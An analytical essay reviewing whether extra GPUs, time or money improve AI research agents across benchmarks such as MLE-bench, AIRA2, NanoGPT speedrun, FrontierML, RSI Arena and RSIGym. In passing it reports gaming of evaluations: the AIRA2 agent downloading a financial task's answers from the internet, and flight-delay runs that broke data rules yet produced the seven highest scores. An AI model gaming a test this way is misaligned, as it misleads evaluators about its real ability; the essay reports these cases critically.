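The evidence that extra time helps is not much stronger than the evidence that extra GPUs help, although Chan and colleagues' conference slides present longer runs and repeated attempts under the heading "Throw more compute at it" and leave out the GPU comparison. If the 11.8% comes from three passes, the paper's default, the 3.1-point gain from the longer run has a 95% interval of roughly −0.4 to +6.6. The 1.6-point gap between 100 hours on one GPU and 24 hours on two is also well within the noise. The best support for extra time comes from the hourly grades, which follow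 the same runs and show medals still accumulating after the first day.

Repeated attempts had a larger effect. Chan and colleagues used a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a competition wins a medal. If an agent made *n* attempts at a competition and *c* of them won medals, then:

pass@k = 1 − (ways to choose *k* attempts from the *n* − *c* that failed) ÷ (ways to choose *k* attempts from all *n*)

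The benchmark score is the average over all competitions. Suppose GPT-4o won a medal in six of its 36 attempts at one competition. A single attempt then has a 17% chance of a medal, and six attempts have about a 70% chance of at least one. For a competition where it never won a medal, the chance stays at zero however many attempts it gets.

With six attempts, GPT-4o's score roughly doubled to 17.0%. o1-preview went from 16.9% with one attempt to 34.1% with eight.

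| Agent and allowance | GPU-hours per competition | Medal rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no GPU, 24 hours | 0 | 9.1% |
| GPT-4o, one A10, 24 hours | 24 | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o, two A10s, 24 hours | 48 | 10.2% |
| GPT-4o, one A10, 100 hours | 100 | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o, one A10, six attempts of 24 hours | 144 | 17.0% |
| o1-preview, one A10, 24 hours | 24 | 16.9% |

The six-attempt score counts a medal if any of the attempts won one, which is generous because in a real competition somebody has to decide which of the six solutions to submit. Chan and colleagues argue in their slides that this way of scoring is reasonable for tasks with automatic scoring, where people can run many attempts and keep the best. But MLE-bench's checking tool only checks whether a file is valid, so the agent would have to choose using its own validation scores. Since AIDE sometimes chooses badly within a single run, an agent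 that had to pick one of six submissions would probably score below 17.0%.

Even so, the doubling helps to explain the GPU result. GPT-4o won six or seven competitions in an average pass, but about 13 if it had six chances at each. It could win each of those 13 on a single A10, but it missed about half of them in any given pass because those attempts went badly. More GPUs wouldn't necessarily prevent bad attempts. The simplest way to benefit from a second GPU would have been to run a second, independent attempt on it, which AIDE wasn't set up to do.

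### Has anyone repeated the comparison with a stronger agent?

Chan and colleagues varied the hardware only for GPT-4o, although o1-preview won twice as many medals. I found no later experiment that runs a stronger agent on MLE-bench with zero, one and two GPUs. Later papers often keep the hardware fixed to compare agents. *Humanize MLE Agents* (2026), for example, gives every run one A10 GPU and six hours.

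The closest available evidence is an estimate in *ScienceFlow* (2026), from Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab. Its agent won medals in 70.2% of attempts with up to two GPUs and 24 hours per competition. Based on records of how many GPUs each task had, the paper estimates that the agent would have won medals in 63.6% of attempts with at most one GPU.

The one-GPU score was calculated from existing runs. The calculation appears to count a medal as lost whenever the agent used two GPUs on the task, which removes 15 of its 158 medals. The agent might still have won some of those medals on one GPU with a smaller model or a longer run, so the 6.7-point drop probably overstates what the second GPU contributed. The agent did use two GPUs on some tasks, which GPT-4o apparently never did.

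A newer benchmark, *InferenceBench* (2026), did rerun an agent on different hardware, but it changed the type of GPU rather than the number. GPT-5.4 had two hours to make a language model answer requests faster. It passed in 10 of 12 cases on an H100 and in 7 of 12 on the older A100. In one scenario, its speed-up fell from 3.5 times to 1.2 times, even though the evaluators measured each against a baseline on the same type of chip. In another, the speed-up appeared to rise, but the scores there varied too much between runs to confirm it.

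## Do more GPUs help an agent that is built to use them?

GPT-4o apparently never used its second GPU on MLE-bench, so the 2024 experiment couldn't show how much a second GPU helps an agent that uses it. AIRA2, an agent from Meta and two British universities, avoids that problem because its software assigns the GPUs, so the language model never has to write code for several at once. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) tested the agent on 30 MLE-bench competitions. It performed much better with eight GPUs than with one, but barely better than with four.

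### How AIRA2 uses eight H200s

A central program, the orchestrator, keeps a database of every solution so far and its score. Eight workers write new solutions. Each worker runs the same language model, Gemini 3.0 Pro in most of the experiments, and has its own H200, 12 processor cores and 120 GB of main memory. The search goes as follows:

1. When a worker is free, the orchestrator picks a parent solution from the database, favouring those with high scores.
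2. It usually asks the worker to change that one solution. In 15% of cases it picks two parents and asks for a combination.
3. The worker inspects the data, writes code, trains models on its GPU and fixes errors until it has something to submit. One piece of code may run for up to nine hours.
4. The orchestrator runs the submission in a separate environment and scores it on data whose answers the worker can't see.
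5. The solution and its score go into the database, and the worker gets another job.

AIRA2's workers do not wait for each other. Suppose seven workers run one-hour jobs while the eighth runs a six-hour job. In six hours, AIRA2 would finish 43 jobs, while a system that worked in rounds would finish eight, because seven GPUs would stand idle until the slow job ended.

The orchestrator ranks the *N* solutions in the database and picks parents with this probability:

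chance of picking the solution ranked *r* = (*N* − *r* + 1)^(1/*T*) ÷ the sum of the same expression over all *N* solutions

Hambardzumyan and colleagues set *T* to 0.2, which makes the exponent 5. With ten solutions in the database, the best has a 45% chance of being the parent, the second best 27% and the fifth best under 4%. The search therefore mostly builds on the best solutions but sometimes uses a weaker one.

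That helped in a competition on predicting magnetic interactions between atoms. One job added a second prediction task to a good solution, and the score fell. Training had used only 15 minutes of the nine hours allowed, so the next job trained a larger model for longer and reached a bronze-medal score. A third job added a data preparation method from a much weaker solution, and the result eventually reached a gold-medal score.

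### One GPU against eight

The main score is the percentile rank, the agent's position on the original Kaggle leaderboard as a percentage. An agent that places 201st among 1,001 entries gets 80%. Unlike the medal rate, it counts progress below the bronze threshold.

| Version of AIRA2 | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One GPU | 41.3% | 56.8% | 63.5% |
| Four GPUs | 56.9% | 71.2% | 76.5% |
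| Eight GPUs | 59.9% | 71.8% | 76.0% |
| Eight GPUs, every solution written from scratch | 54.7% | 64.0% | 65.2% |
| Eight GPUs, workers score their own solutions | 43.4% | 56.8% | 56.3% |
| Eight GPUs, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.7% | 81.5% | 83.1% |

All versions but the last use Gemini 3.0 Pro, and the standard errors are between 3 and 4.5 points.

Going from one GPU to eight raised the 24-hour score by 15 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 25. The medal rate rose from 41% to 58%. This is far stronger evidence of a hardware effect than anything in the 2024 experiment.

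But nearly all of the gain came with the first four GPUs. The next four added 0.6 points at 24 hours and nothing at 72 hours. Replacing Gemini 3.0 with Gemini 3.1 on the same eight GPUs added 9.7 points at 24 hours, much more than the last four GPUs did.

Eight workers also have eight times the processor cores and main memory of one, and eight copies of the language model produce reasoning and code at the same time. Some of the 15 points may come from that extra reasoning, especially in competitions on small tables of data, where a GPU matters little. An experiment in which eight workers shared one GPU would separate the effect of the extra reasoning from that of the extra GPUs, but Hambardzumyan and colleagues didn't run one.

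The effect of extra search probably varies a lot by competition. With eight GPUs and Gemini 3.0, AIRA2 had reached 100% after three hours in the competition on mRNA vaccines, so more hardware couldn't have raised that score. In a competition on detecting toxic comments, it was at 8% after both three hours and 72 hours. In one on reading chemical structures from images, it climbed from 20% to 69% over the same period. The paper gives results by competition only for eight GPUs, so it isn't clear which competitions produced the 15 points.

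Hambardzumyan and colleagues also compare one GPU and eight at equal GPU-hours, to test whether eight GPUs do more than save time. Eight GPUs for three hours scored 3.1 points higher than one GPU for 24 hours. The lead grew to 5.2 points at 96 GPU-hours and 7.5 at 144. However, a single GPU would need four days to use 96 GPU-hours and six days to use 144, and the paper says each run lasted three days. It doesn't explain where the later one-GPU scores come from. Its main results table confirms only the 3.1-point lead, which is smaller than the standard error of either score.

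### What does building on earlier results add?

In one test, all eight workers wrote every solution from scratch, with no memory of their own earlier attempts, and the system submitted the best one. This is the simplest way to use several GPUs because the workers don't need to coordinate.

After three hours, the eight independent workers, which started from scratch, were 13.4 points ahead of the single GPU. The full system, which also built on earlier solutions, was another 5.2 points ahead. By 72 hours, the independent workers' lead over the single GPU had shrunk to 1.7 points, and the full system was 10.8 points ahead of them. The independent workers had gained only 1.2 points in the 48 hours after the first day.

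Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that parallel work without shared results wastes seven of the eight GPUs. Their test doesn't quite show that, because the workers couldn't build on their own results either. A fairer test of sharing would run eight separate copies of the one-GPU system, each improving its own solutions for 72 hours, and submit the best of the eight results. If the system could tell which result was best, those copies would score above 63.5%, and possibly well above it.

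Reliable scoring mattered as much as the extra GPUs. When the workers split the data and scored their solutions themselves, the eight-GPU system got 56.8% at 24 hours, the same as one GPU with hidden scoring. The eight-GPU system then got slightly worse. Hambardzumyan and colleagues give an example of the kind of scoring mistake that causes this. An agent's code compared text labels with numbers, so the measured error was a perfect 0.0 whatever the model predicted. A search that relies on such a score keeps building on a worthless solution, and more GPUs only produce more versions of it.

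AIRA2 holds back 20% of the labelled examples for the hidden scoring, half to guide the search and half to choose the final submission, so its models train on less data than those of its rivals.

Hidden scoring doesn't stop every shortcut. AIRA2 with eight H200s beat the best published result on 11 of the 20 research tasks in AIRS-Bench, but an audit of its code found problems with five of those 11. In a task on financial questions, the agent downloaded the answers from the internet during one run. Hambardzumyan and colleagues acknowledge that on MLE-bench, a longer search might also give the model more chances to recall a published Kaggle solution that it saw in training. Some of the benefit of more GPUs could therefore come from better recall.

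### Is AIRA2 better for the same GPU time?

With Gemini 3.1 and eight H200s, AIRA2 achieved a percentile rank of 81.5% at 24 hours and 83.1% at 72. Its strongest rival, CobraAgent from the company Dalpha, scored 72.7% with one GPU in 24 hours. AIRA2 had used eight times as many GPU-hours as CobraAgent at 24 hours and 24 times as many at 72. CobraAgent won medals more often, in 78.9% of attempts against AIRA2's 72.2% at 24 hours and 76.7% at 72, but AIRA2 won far more golds.

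Hambardzumyan and colleagues also state that AIRA2 surpasses the strongest rivals on a budget of 24 GPU-hours. Their own numbers don't support this:

| Agent | Language model | GPUs × hours | Percentile rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| CobraAgent | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash | 1 × 24 | 72.7% |
| AIRA2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 × 3 | 71.7% |
| FM-Agent 2.0 | Gemini 3.0 Pro | 1 × 24 | 69.6% |
| AIRA2 | Gemini 3.0 Pro | 8 × 3 | 59.9% |
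| AIRA2 | Gemini 3.0 Pro | 1 × 24 | 56.8% |

AIRA2 scores a point lower than CobraAgent, which is close enough to call a tie. Elsewhere in the paper, Hambardzumyan and colleagues say only that AIRA2 matches CobraAgent.

The GPU-hours may not be equal either. By peak arithmetic speed, an H200 can do about as much computation in one hour as the A10 that MLE-bench normally provides can do in eight. The paper gives the number of GPUs that each rival used but not the type. If CobraAgent ran on an A10, AIRA2 had about eight times as much total computing power and only tied. However, AIRA2 needed only three hours of elapsed time, which is an advantage when results are needed quickly.

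The fairest comparison of designs is with FM-Agent 2.0, because it uses the same language model as the standard AIRA2. When each has one GPU for 24 hours, FM-Agent scores almost 13 points higher. AIRA2 overtakes it at 24 hours only with four or eight GPUs, and then leads by about two points. So a large part of AIRA2's gain from extra GPUs makes up for its low score with one. Hambardzumyan and colleagues accept that their design may be a poor choice for a single GPU. FM-Agent might gain much less from seven more GPUs than the 15 points AIRA2 does, since it has already found many of the improvements that AIRA2 needs the extra GPUs to find.

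### Why do the returns diminish?

Even with perfect scoring and no waiting, picking the best of many tries has diminishing returns. Suppose that each try produces a solution of random quality, that the qualities follow a normal distribution, and that the tries are independent. The best of *n* tries will on average be this many standard deviations above the mean:

expected best of *n* = ∫ *x* · *n* · φ(*x*) · Φ(*x*)^(*n* − 1) d*x*

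Here φ is the density of the standard normal distribution, and Φ(*x*) is the chance that a single try scores below *x*. The expression averages every possible best score, weighting each by the chance that one try gets that score and all the others score lower.

| Number of tries | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 1.9 |
| 80 | 2.4 |

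An agent with time for 10 tries on one GPU would have time for 20 on two GPUs and 80 on eight. The first 10 tries add 1.5 standard deviations to its expected best score, the second GPU adds about 0.3, and the next six together add less than 0.6.

Noisy scoring shrinks these gains further. If the correlation between measured and true quality is 0.5, the true quality of the chosen solution improves only half as much, so 80 tries give a gain of 1.2 standard deviations instead of 2.4. Similar tries also help less than independent ones, and copies of one language model tend to have similar ideas.

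Extra GPUs have a different effect when an agent builds on its earlier results, because each success raises the starting point for the next try. In a simple model, every change shifts a solution's quality by a random amount with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and the agent keeps only improvements. With one GPU, the agent gains 0.4 per try on average, or 32 over 80 tries in a row. With eight GPUs, it can try eight changes at once and keep the best, which gains 1.4 per round on average. In the time one GPU needs for 80 tries, the agent with eight GPUs completes 80 rounds and gains 114, about 3.6 times as much for eight times the hardware. If it stops after 80 tries in total, it completes only ten rounds and gains 14, less than half as much as with one GPU.

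In this model, sequential search does better at equal GPU-hours, whereas AIRA2 did slightly better with eight GPUs. Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute their result to variety. A single line of improvements can get stuck at a solution that no small change improves, and eight workers exploring different changes are more likely to get past it. The model leaves out such dead ends because it assumes that improvements never run out. The better strategy on a real task depends on how often the agent gets stuck.

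Hambardzumyan and colleagues also fitted a formula to AIRA2's scores with one, two, four and eight workers:

percentile rank = 100 × *g* ÷ (*g* + 1), where *g* = 0.973 × log(2.631*t* + 1) × log(4.854*N* + 1)

*N* is the number of workers and *t* is the number of hours. Base-10 logarithms reproduce the published scores. At 24 hours the formula gives 57% for one worker, 64% for two, 70% for four, 74% for eight and 77% for sixteen, so each doubling adds less than the one before. The formula explains 98% of the variation in the average scores, but much of that variation comes from scores rising over time within the same runs. It overestimates the gain from four workers to eight, predicting about four points where the experiment found 0.6. It also implies that enough hardware would bring the average to 100%, which is hard to believe given the competition where AIRA2 was still at 8% after three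 days.

For a fixed number of GPU-hours *C*, the formula implies that the best number of workers is √(0.54*C*). With 192 GPU-hours, that means about ten workers running for 19 hours. When the formula is refitted for Gemini 3.1, the best split becomes four workers for 48 hours, so the right number of GPUs depends on the language model. The refitted formula is less reliable, though. It predicts 62% for eight workers at three hours, but AIRA2 scored 71.7%.

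### Sixteen GPUs for one night

SkyPilot's overnight run, in which Claude Code submitted about 910 five-minute experiments to sixteen GPUs, shows the same flattening. SkyPilot develops the software that scheduled the jobs, so it has an interest in showing that many GPUs are useful.

| Experiments | What the agent mainly worked on | Improvement (bits per byte) | Improvement per 100 experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
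| First 200 | Training settings | 0.022 | 0.011 |
| 200–420 | Model width | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| 420–560 | Settings for the wider model | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| 560–700 | Optimiser | 0.001 | 0.0007 |
| 700–910 | Combinations of final settings | Under 0.0001 | Almost none |

About three quarters of the improvement came from the first 200 experiments, which took a little over two hours at 90 an hour. One GPU would have needed about 20 hours to run them. The last quarter of the improvement took the remaining six hours on sixteen GPUs, or nearly 100 GPU-hours.

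SkyPilot says widening the model helped more than all the earlier tuning combined, but its own figures show a gain of 0.022 from the tuning and 0.004 from the widening. The later gains are also hard to separate from the effect of the hardware, because the agent moved its most promising candidates to the faster H200s.

According to SkyPilot, the sixteen GPUs changed how the agent searched as well as how fast. An agent with one GPU has to try a change and look at the result before choosing the next. With sixteen, Claude Code tested 10 to 13 variants at a time. It could test all twelve combinations of three values for one setting and four for another in a single five-minute wave, and so find pairs of values that only work well together. It also compared six model widths at once, whereas an agent with one GPU might have tried a single new width, seen no improvement and moved on.

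This is plausible, but SkyPilot didn't run the one-GPU agent. Its claim that sixteen GPUs reached the same result nine times faster compares eight real hours with 72 simulated ones. Seventy-two hours is about how long 700 experiments would take at ten an hour, so the ninefold speedup is a ratio of experiment throughput. A real one-GPU agent would choose each experiment after seeing the last result, so it could skip much of a twelve-way grid. It might need far fewer than 700 experiments, or it might get stuck early and never reach the same score.

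### Eight H200s for up to nine days

A much larger set of runs comes from Prime Intellect, a company that trains models and builds tools for automated research. In its *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, 18 language models made 153 attempts at a version of the NanoGPT speedrun, each with eight H200 GPUs and no internet access. The agent changes the optimiser and related settings of a small language model, and its score is the number of training steps the model needs to reach a fixed loss. The starting recipe takes 3,290 steps and the human record is 2,600. Because the score counts steps and not minutes, a faster GPU can help only by letting the agent run more experiments.

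The runs don't compare different numbers of GPUs, but the results in Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* show how much agents gain from more time on the same eight:

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Steps at the end | Experiments | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 811 | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 292 | 2.9 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 963 | 6.1 days |
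| Muse Spark 1.1 | 3,240 | 3,232 | 489 | 3.7 days |

Fable 5 removed 280 steps on the first day and another 284 over the next 7.7 days, or about 37 a day. Muse Spark removed only eight more steps after the first day, though it had more than 500 GPU-hours available in that time. GPT-5.6 Sol ran over three times as many experiments as Opus 5 but finished 122 steps behind it.

Prime Intellect attributes such gaps to how the models run and interpret experiments, since most models find similar ideas. Weaker models drop an idea after one bad run, or after a crash caused by their own code. Stronger ones repeat borderline experiments and return to rejected ideas once the rest of the recipe has changed. Late in its run, Fable 5 began testing pairs of changes that made the result worse separately but better together. More GPUs would let any agent run such tests, but the agent would still have to think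 of them.

The final scores benefit from some parallel search outside the agent's own allowance. For most models, Prime Intellect started at least three runs, compared them after about 24 hours and continued the most promising. Two runs of the same agent typically differ by 54 steps at that point, which implies a standard deviation of about 48 if the results are roughly normal. The best of three should then beat the average run by about 40 steps. That gain is larger than the gap between Fable 5 and Opus 5 after 24 hours, but three runs use three times the GPU-hours of one.

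An earlier experiment, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), used far more hardware. Over two weeks in the spring, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 used about 14,000 H200-hours on some 10,000 training runs, although they had trouble using idle GPUs efficiently. The best recipe, from Opus 4.7, took 2,930 steps. By August, Kimi K3 had matched that step count in 3.6 days on eight H200s, or about 690 H200-hours.

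Kimi K3 matched the spring's best result with about a twentieth of the GPU time, though the two results aren't strictly comparable. The 14,000 hours cover both agents and several separate sessions, including one in which they had to propose new ideas, none of which worked. The spring agents could also read other people's published recipes, while Kimi K3 worked offline but may have learned some of the same methods in training.

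## Does a larger compute budget help when the agent decides how to spend it?

FrontierML gives agents money in place of a fixed machine, and the strongest agent scored well above its own starting point when it had more to spend. Induction Labs published the benchmark on October 13, 2026. In each of its 21 tasks, the agent gets a task description, a few validation samples, a computer without a GPU for 12 hours, and a wallet with $10, $50 or $200. It has to deliver a working model, which then runs on an H100 with no network connection and faces a large hidden test set. (Synthetic Sciences has a different benchmark with the same name. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) describes that one, which has 25 tasks and gives agents 12 hours with access to H100s.)

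In *Import AI 481*, Clark (2026) reports the average scores at $10 and $200. EconoTimes' *Larger Budgets Lift Scores for Some AI Models* (2026) adds Claude Opus 5.5's score at $50.

| Who spends the money | $10 | $50 | $200 | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human researcher | 56.0 | | 66.1 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.4 | 52.4 | 58.8 | 3.1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 25.5 | | 29.6 | 0.9 |

The last column spreads the gain evenly over the doublings between the smallest and largest budgets:

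gain per doubling = (score at $200 − score at $10) ÷ log₂(200 ÷ 10)

Opus gained 13.4 points as its budget rose twentyfold, from $10 to $200, which is about 3.1 points per doubling. The gain per doubling did not shrink as the budget grew, at 3.0 points up to $50 and 3.2 after that. The gain per dollar fell steeply, with the first extra $40 adding 7 points and the next $150 adding 6.4.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, the highest-ranked model whose weights anyone can download, gained much less. With $200 it was still almost 16 points behind Opus with $10. If it kept gaining 0.9 points each time its budget doubled, it would need about $20 million per task to catch up, so a small budget clearly wasn't its main problem.

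The human researcher scored higher with $10 than Opus did with $50. At its rate of improvement, Opus would need about $110 to match the researcher's $10 score. But Opus gained more than the researcher from each doubling of the budget, which narrowed the gap from 10.6 points to 7.3. This is the opposite of the pattern METR (2026) describes as typical, in which returns to spending diminish faster for agents than for people. The two findings aren't directly comparable, though, because a $10 budget doesn't cover a researcher's pay.

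Induction Labs concludes that stronger agents reliably improve their submissions when they have more capital. The scores of Opus and Kimi fit that conclusion. However, neither Clark nor EconoTimes gives a margin of error, and the human baseline is a single researcher.

### What the wallet can buy

At the $2.50 an hour that Spheron charged for an H100 in the spring, the smallest budget, $10, pays for four GPU-hours, and the largest, $200, pays for 80. The smallest is enough to run one H100 for a third of the session, and the largest is enough to run six throughout. A larger budget therefore lets the agent rent more GPUs, rent them for longer, or both.

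Agents can also spend the budget on data and on tokens from other language models through OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many of them. An agent with $200 might pay for a stronger model to write training examples and then train on one GPU for an hour. The 13.4 points are the effect of money, and the published scores don't show how much of that effect came from computing power.

The tasks let agents use compute in very different ways. In a screenshot-generation task, the best agent fine-tuned an image generator with LoRA. Other high-scoring agents had a language model write a drawing program and then rendered the result, which needs hardly any training. Across the benchmark, agents trained a new model from scratch or added newly trained parts to an existing one in 28% of attempts.

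The finished model has to run on a single H100 regardless of the agent's budget. An agent with $200 can train for longer than an agent with $10, but it can't submit a model too large for that GPU.

### Equal budgets and unequal use

Induction Labs varied the budget, but many other studies give every agent the same budget and compare how much each one used. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave each of ten agents 1,000 GPU-hours, six days and $300 of credit for its own inference. Each agent had to turn a pre-trained NVIDIA model with about 30 billion parameters into a useful assistant.

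The first measure of success is a rating based on votes from website visitors who compared pairs of anonymous answers. It adjusts for answer length and formatting, and a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the votes. The second measure, benchmark progress, is how much of the gap between the untrained model and NVIDIA's own assistant version the agent closed, taking the median of 12 tests.

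| Agent | GPU-hours used | Benchmark progress | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 1,000 | 45% | 938 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 999 | 41% | 887 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 974 | 42% | 1,025 |
| GLM-5.3 | 932 | 52% | 1,024 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 761 | 76% | 1,095 |
| Kimi K3 | 666 | 35% | 982 |
| Step 5 Preview | 637 | 32% | 934 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 613 | 57% | 1,002 |
| Grok 4.7 | 303 | 47% | 1,038 |
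| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19 | 41% | 981 |

NVIDIA's own version had a rating of 1,094, so GPT-6 Astra matched it on this measure. Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped after 12 hours and used 19 GPU-hours, but people preferred its model to those of the two agents that used about 1,000 GPU-hours.

GPU-hours had a rank correlation of −0.21 with the human rating and −0.01 with benchmark progress. A rank correlation of +1 means two lists are in the same order, −1 means they are in opposite orders, and 0 means no relation.

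Ten agents are too few to estimate the correlations precisely. Huang and colleagues note that a correlation would have to be above about 0.65 or below about −0.65 for chance to be an unlikely explanation. A standard approximation gives 95% intervals of roughly −0.75 to +0.5 for the correlation with the rating and −0.65 to +0.64 for the correlation with benchmark progress. Both intervals are consistent with a fairly strong positive relation. Removing DeepSeek V4.1 Flash alone would change the correlation with the rating from −0.21 to +0.05.

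DeepSeek's model had the lowest rating at least partly because its answers were so short, with a median of 61 tokens. In a second stage, each agent received the votes on its own model and up to 500 more GPU-hours. DeepSeek's median answer grew to 508 tokens, and its gap to NVIDIA's version shrank from 207 points to 35. Learning that people wanted fuller answers probably helped DeepSeek more than the extra GPU time did. Only DeepSeek and MiniMax used up their GPU allowance in that stage. DeepSeek's benchmark progress rose by 4 percentage points, while MiniMax's fell by 18.

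GPU-hours weren't the only limit in the first stage either. Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra were the two highest-rated agents. Grok spent nearly all of its $300 credit by hour 102 and had to stop with almost 700 GPU-hours left, so extra GPU-hours wouldn't have helped it without more credit. Astra spent $288. The shared cluster was also too small to supply every agent's full allowance. Its 64 GPUs could provide at most 9,216 GPU-hours in six days, while the ten allowances totaled 10,000.

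The hours in the table include training that did not contribute to the final model. GPT-6 Astra submitted its final version at hour 43 and Muse Spark at hour 56. Both kept training afterward, but neither chose a later model to replace its submission.

Huang and colleagues say their results suggest that a larger allowance alone won't ensure better outcomes, but they add that this doesn't make compute unimportant. The suggestion is convincing for Gemini, which left 98% of its hours unused. The experiment provides little evidence about how a larger allowance would affect the other agents, because no agent was given one.

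### The same agent, 52 times

Comparing different agents makes it hard to separate the effect of compute from the effect of skill. A skilled agent might reach a good model in fewer hours, which would hide any benefit of using more hours. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, avoided this problem by running each of six combinations of scaffold and language model 52 times on one task, for a total of 312 runs.

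The agent had to improve a program that predicts whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late. The program fits decision trees, so the agent had four processor cores and no GPU. The agent could use 18,000 CPU-seconds, or 75 minutes with all four cores busy, and run 40 counted experiments. The score was the chance that the finished program ranks a late flight above a punctual one, measured on a million flights the agent never saw. The starting program scored 0.715, and runs that obeyed the data rules averaged about 0.74.

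Among runs of the same combination, CPU time correlated with score at +0.55 (95% interval +0.45 to +0.63), and the correlation was positive in all six combinations. The number of models a run fitted correlated with score at only +0.09. All 95 runs that used under a quarter of the CPU budget still carried out their 40 experiments, but with methods that needed less computation. Higher-scoring runs tended to do more computation per experiment.

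The correlation fell to +0.43 among rule-abiding runs that used more than a quarter of the budget, +0.29 among those that used more than half, and +0.12 among those that used more than three quarters. A correlation tends to shrink when all the runs have used similar amounts, so this drop isn't good evidence of diminishing returns.

Some of the improvement was specific to flights from 2006, the year of both the flights the agents tuned their programs on and the hidden test flights. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka tried the programs on flights from 2007, only a third of the average gain remained, so extra CPU time may have helped less with predicting delays in general than the +0.55 suggests.

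### Compute allowed and compute used

Neither −0.21 nor +0.55 measures what a larger allowance would do for an agent. For one agent on one task, that effect is:

effect of a larger allowance = average score under the larger limit − average score under the smaller limit

To measure the effect of a larger compute budget, an experimenter has to set both limits. The two correlations instead compare runs that all had the same limit but used different amounts of compute.

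A larger budget may not raise scores even when runs that use more compute score higher. Suppose an agent may use ten GPU-hours. In half of its runs it chooses a small model, uses two hours and scores 60. In the other half it chooses a large model, uses eight hours and scores 70. Hours and scores correlate perfectly, but no run reaches the limit, so raising it to 20 hours could easily leave the average at 65. Lowering it to five hours would cut half the runs short.

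Suppose another agent always uses all ten hours. Because its usage never varies, we can't calculate a correlation, but a higher limit might still improve every run.

In the flight-delay runs, the agents mostly behaved like the one that stops early. Of the 302 runs that followed the data rules, 232 used no more than three quarters of their allotted CPU time. A higher CPU limit would probably have changed little in those runs unless it also changed the agents' plans. In the 95 runs that used the least CPU time, the cap of 40 experiments was closer to constraining the agent than the CPU limit was.

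An agent's progress can also affect how much compute it uses. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka point out that an agent may continue because its search is going well, which would produce a positive correlation even if the extra CPU time added nothing. Success can also lead an agent to stop early, as Gemini 3.8 Flash did in RSI Arena after its model answered 59 of 60 questions correctly on a test the agent had written itself. An agent that was doing badly might have kept training for days, and this pattern would push the correlation down.

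The flight-delay study gives a better estimate of how much extra compute can help, although here the evaluator rather than the agent decides how to use it. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka calculated what would happen if someone ran an agent several times, rejected programs that broke the data rules, and kept the remaining program that did best on the 2006 validation flights.

| Attempts | Median score of the chosen program | Gain over one attempt |
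|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7412 | |
| 3 | 0.7493 | 0.0081 |
| 5 | 0.7526 | 0.0114 |
| 10 | 0.7548 | 0.0136 |

Three attempts used three times as much CPU time and about three times as many tokens as one. The gain comes from the extra attempts, since the calculation changes nothing else, and it is substantial compared with the average improvement of about 0.028 over the starting program. On the 2007 flights, however, the gain from three attempts fell to 0.0022.

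Rejecting rule-breaking runs before picking the highest score matters a great deal. Only ten of the 312 runs broke the data rules, but they included the seven highest scores. Someone who kept the highest score from many attempts would probably have kept one from a run that broke the rules.

### Doubling the budget in RSIGym

Meng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *RSIGym*, built an environment in which the experimenter can change an agent's budget and leave everything else the same. The agent works on a computer with no GPU and pays for five services:

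- training a model
- running a model
- getting text from stronger models
- evaluating a candidate
- renting temporary computers for other work

A central system checks the agent's balance before each purchase and records the cost afterwards. The agent can look up its balance at any time. When the money runs out, the system blocks further purchases and stops any training in progress.

The agent's job is to improve a 35-billion-parameter language model and the scaffold around it. Six agents each had $500 per benchmark on five benchmarks. Meng and colleagues then repeated the work with $1,000 for two agents, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, on two of the benchmarks. These were SWE-bench Verified, which consists of fixing bugs in real software, and Terminal-Bench, which consists of command-line tasks.

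The results were mixed. Astra's systems solved 7 more of 300 attempts on SWE-bench and 5 more of 267 on Terminal-Bench, gains of about 2 percentage points each. Opus's system gained more than that on SWE-bench, but on Terminal-Bench it solved 16 fewer of the 267 attempts, a loss of 6 points, even though Opus spent $869 instead of $440.

Each of these comparisons is between two single runs. If the attempts were independent, the standard error of each difference would be about 4 points, so Astra's gains are well within the noise and Opus's loss is only about one and a half standard errors. Testing both systems on the same tasks reduces that noise somewhat. But the 4-point estimate excludes the variation in how well an agent's research goes from run to run, which the flight-delay runs showed.

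RSIGym's results are therefore compatible with both no effect of budget and a gain of about 3 points per doubling, like the one Opus 5.5 had in FrontierML, though this comparison is rough because the two benchmarks use different scales. FrontierML was more likely to detect an effect because its largest budget was 20 times its smallest. If each doubling adds the same amount, a twentyfold increase has 4.3 times the effect of one doubling. The number of runs needed to detect an effect falls with the square of its size, so a twentyfold range would need about a nineteenth as many runs as a single doubling.

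None of the agents used up its $1,000, but the larger budget still seems to have changed how Opus worked on Terminal-Bench. Opus spent 88% of its budget when it had $500 and 87% when it had $1,000, so its spending roughly doubled. Two runs are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that a budget can affect an agent's plans even if the agent doesn't use it all.

### Why might extra money not help?

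More training often made the models worse. Within the $500 runs, Meng and colleagues made ten comparisons between a more heavily trained candidate and a less trained or untrained one, using the same scaffold and tasks. The more heavily trained candidate scored lower in eight of them. The tests were small, but several agents responded to such results by choosing lighter training.

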